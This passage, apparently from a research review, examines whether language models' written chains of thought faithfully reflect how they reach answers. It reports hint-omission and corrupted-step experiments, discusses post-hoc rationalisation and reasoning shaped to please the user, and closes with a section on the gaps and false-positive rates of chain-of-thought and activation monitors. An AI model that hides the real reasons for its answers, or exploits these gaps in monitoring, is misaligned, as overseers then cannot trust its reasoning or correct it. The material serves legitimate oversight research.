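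Another of their experiments shows that further text can change a finished answer. They added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to completed responses and let the models continue. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on Logical Deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65.0%. Checking may not explain every gain. Both models also improved greatly on GPQA-Diamond, but they started at 0% and 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the extra text may have helped them finish or format an answer. The experiment makes it plausible that models can check their answers in writing, but it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

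Another defence is that a correct explanation is still correct when someone writes it after reaching the conclusion. A chess player may see a strong move at a glance and then explain that it pins the queen. Her explanation justifies the move even though she gives it afterwards. If the pin caught her eye, the explanation also describes how she found the move.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short narrative can't include everything in a computation spread across a whole network. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other metrics. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when given a larger inference-time budget.

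Their title responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

The distinction is sound, but some omissions matter more than others. If a doctor gives good medical reasons for recommending a drug, leaving out a minor consideration does no harm. It does matter if she leaves out that the manufacturer paid her and she would otherwise have recommended something else. The hint experiments are closer to the second case because they select hints that changed the answer. A chain of thought can therefore pass a test of whether its text affects the answer and still omit the factor that changed the answer.

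This defence also applies only if the explanation is correct. It doesn't cover the claim about Rooney, or the false premises that models generated when researchers steered them. The defence is more plausible for the Mbappé sentence, where the obvious explanation is true and the model probably represents the relevant facts at the colon.

### Where the model needs to reason in writing

A third reply is that unfaithfulness is easiest to find where reasoning isn't needed. The blogger nostalgebraist compares corrupted-chain experiments to a machine that makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you say "French", you contradict what the machine made you say, and your answer counts as unfaithful. A comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* makes a similar point about hints and simple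 loopholes, which a model can exploit with very little hidden reasoning. The commenter is more hopeful about cases that are too difficult for a model to work out without writing.

The evidence supports this for how models produce their answers. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them more often on common-sense questions. Early answers were also hard to find in multi-step arithmetic and counting tasks. But even when a model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer, the text may leave out some of the reasons for that answer. For example, a model could write out a long calculation but choose its starting assumption to please the user.

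The architecture explains why some problems need written steps. A layer can use what lower layers computed at the same and earlier positions, but a result from layer 20 can't go back to layer 1 unless the model writes it as a token. A model with 32 layers can therefore apply at most 32 layers in sequence to produce one token, and up to 32n to produce n tokens. Each token passes on only a little information. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the limit is

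log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits.

Readers can see everything that passes through this bottleneck, which nostalgebraist considers a great advantage over other ways of studying models. They can still misread it, since a model could use words in unusual senses.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three hypotheses about what mainly drives multi-step reasoning and argues that researchers should focus on hidden states.

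| Hypothesis | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Probes find answers before the text gives them, and interventions on hidden states can improve reasoning | Many of the experiments also change the amount of computation |
| Written text | In some systems the answer has to follow from explicit steps | Ordinary chains often omit what influenced the answer |
| Extra computation | On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit | It doesn't explain why particular internal states matter |

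Wang prefers the first as a working assumption. Wang writes that evidence against it would include finding that editing the text changes answers more than intervening on hidden states does, with computation held equal, or that extra computation alone reproduces the gains. nostalgebraist adds that models benefit from filler tokens only after special training, and that these tokens don't allow longer sequences of dependent steps because they carry no information.

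The first two hypotheses are more compatible than the paper suggests. When a model counts digits to decide whether a number is even or odd, its hidden states compute each new count, the text stores it, and the hidden states use it at the next step, so the task needs both. For oversight, how much of a given task has to pass through the text matters more than which hypothesis is right. Wang accepts that the text can be central in tasks that require explicit intermediate steps.

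### How much a corrupted step matters

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much models rely on individual steps. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the model's confidence with its confidence after the full, correct chain. They defined confidence as a margin,

m = (score of the correct answer − highest score of any other token) / S,

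where S is the typical spread of that model's scores. The loss from the error, in percent, is

loss = 100 × (m(full) − m(corrupted)) / |m(full)|.

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the loss is 75%. If it rises from 8 to 12, the loss is −50%, meaning the model became more confident in the correct answer after the error. The table shows the average loss on PrOntoQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the step at which an error caused the largest loss.

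| Model | PrOntoQA: loss | Costliest step | GSM8K: loss | Costliest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 16 of 16 | 96.7% | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3% | 16 of 16 | 96.1% | 5 of 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5% | 11 of 16 | 61.5% | 6 of 8 |

On GSM8K, all three models depended heavily on their written reasoning. Gemma was right on 99% of the PrOntoQA problems but became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning was corrupted and cut short. Ye and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation. The result suggests that Gemma could reach the answer without the written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning gave false reasons for the answer.

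They also conclude that a "reasoning horizon" lies consistently at 70 to 85% of the chain, after which the text has little or even negative influence. But across their three tasks, the step where an error caused the largest loss fell anywhere from 63% to 100% of the way through. For two models on PrOntoQA it was the last step, so there was no later text whose influence could decay. And because they deleted everything after the error, a small loss at a late step may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough. They acknowledge this limitation. The study gives good evidence that reliance on the text differs between tasks and models, but weaker evidence that it generally ends at a particular point.

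### What this means for oversight

People who monitor a model's written reasoning should not assume that the model was undecided until it stated its answer, or that a reason missing from the text played no part. The text can still be useful, because it can contain plans and intermediate results that a single probe score can't show. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that developers ask whether the chain of thought contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. Its experiments suggest that it might. METR recommends thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult tasks than as an account of its reasoning.

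Anthropic's researchers were more cautious that year. They wrote that monitoring would need more faithful chains of thought, evidence that chains are more faithful in realistic settings, or another way to rule out misbehaviour when the chain is unfaithful.

Activation readouts could help a monitor because they can indicate that an answer has settled before the text gives it, which is a reason not to take later expressions of doubt at face value. They may also flag a suspicious response before the model has written anything, as Mirtaheri and Belkin propose.

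The early probes are too inaccurate to rely on alone. Suppose 5% of responses are motivated, and a probe flags 70% of those and 30% of the rest. That corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.77, within the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin report. In 1,000 responses, the probe would correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag 285, so about nine in ten flags would be false. Such a probe could select responses for closer inspection, but a flag alone would not justify blocking one.

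Developers would also need to retest a readout whenever they retrain the model. Li and colleagues classified 57.6% of steps as confabulated in Qwen2.5-32B and 37.4% in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The share of steps with a strong conflict between the signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Whatever these categories measure, a monitor adjusted to the first model would be applied to a different mix of cases in the second.

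A developer who suspects a particular hint can remove it and rerun the question, which tests the hint's influence more directly than a probe does. Probes would be most valuable when nobody knows what the hidden influence is. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested their probes only on multiple-choice questions with hints they inserted themselves, and they say it remains to be seen whether the results carry over to other tasks and subtler biases.
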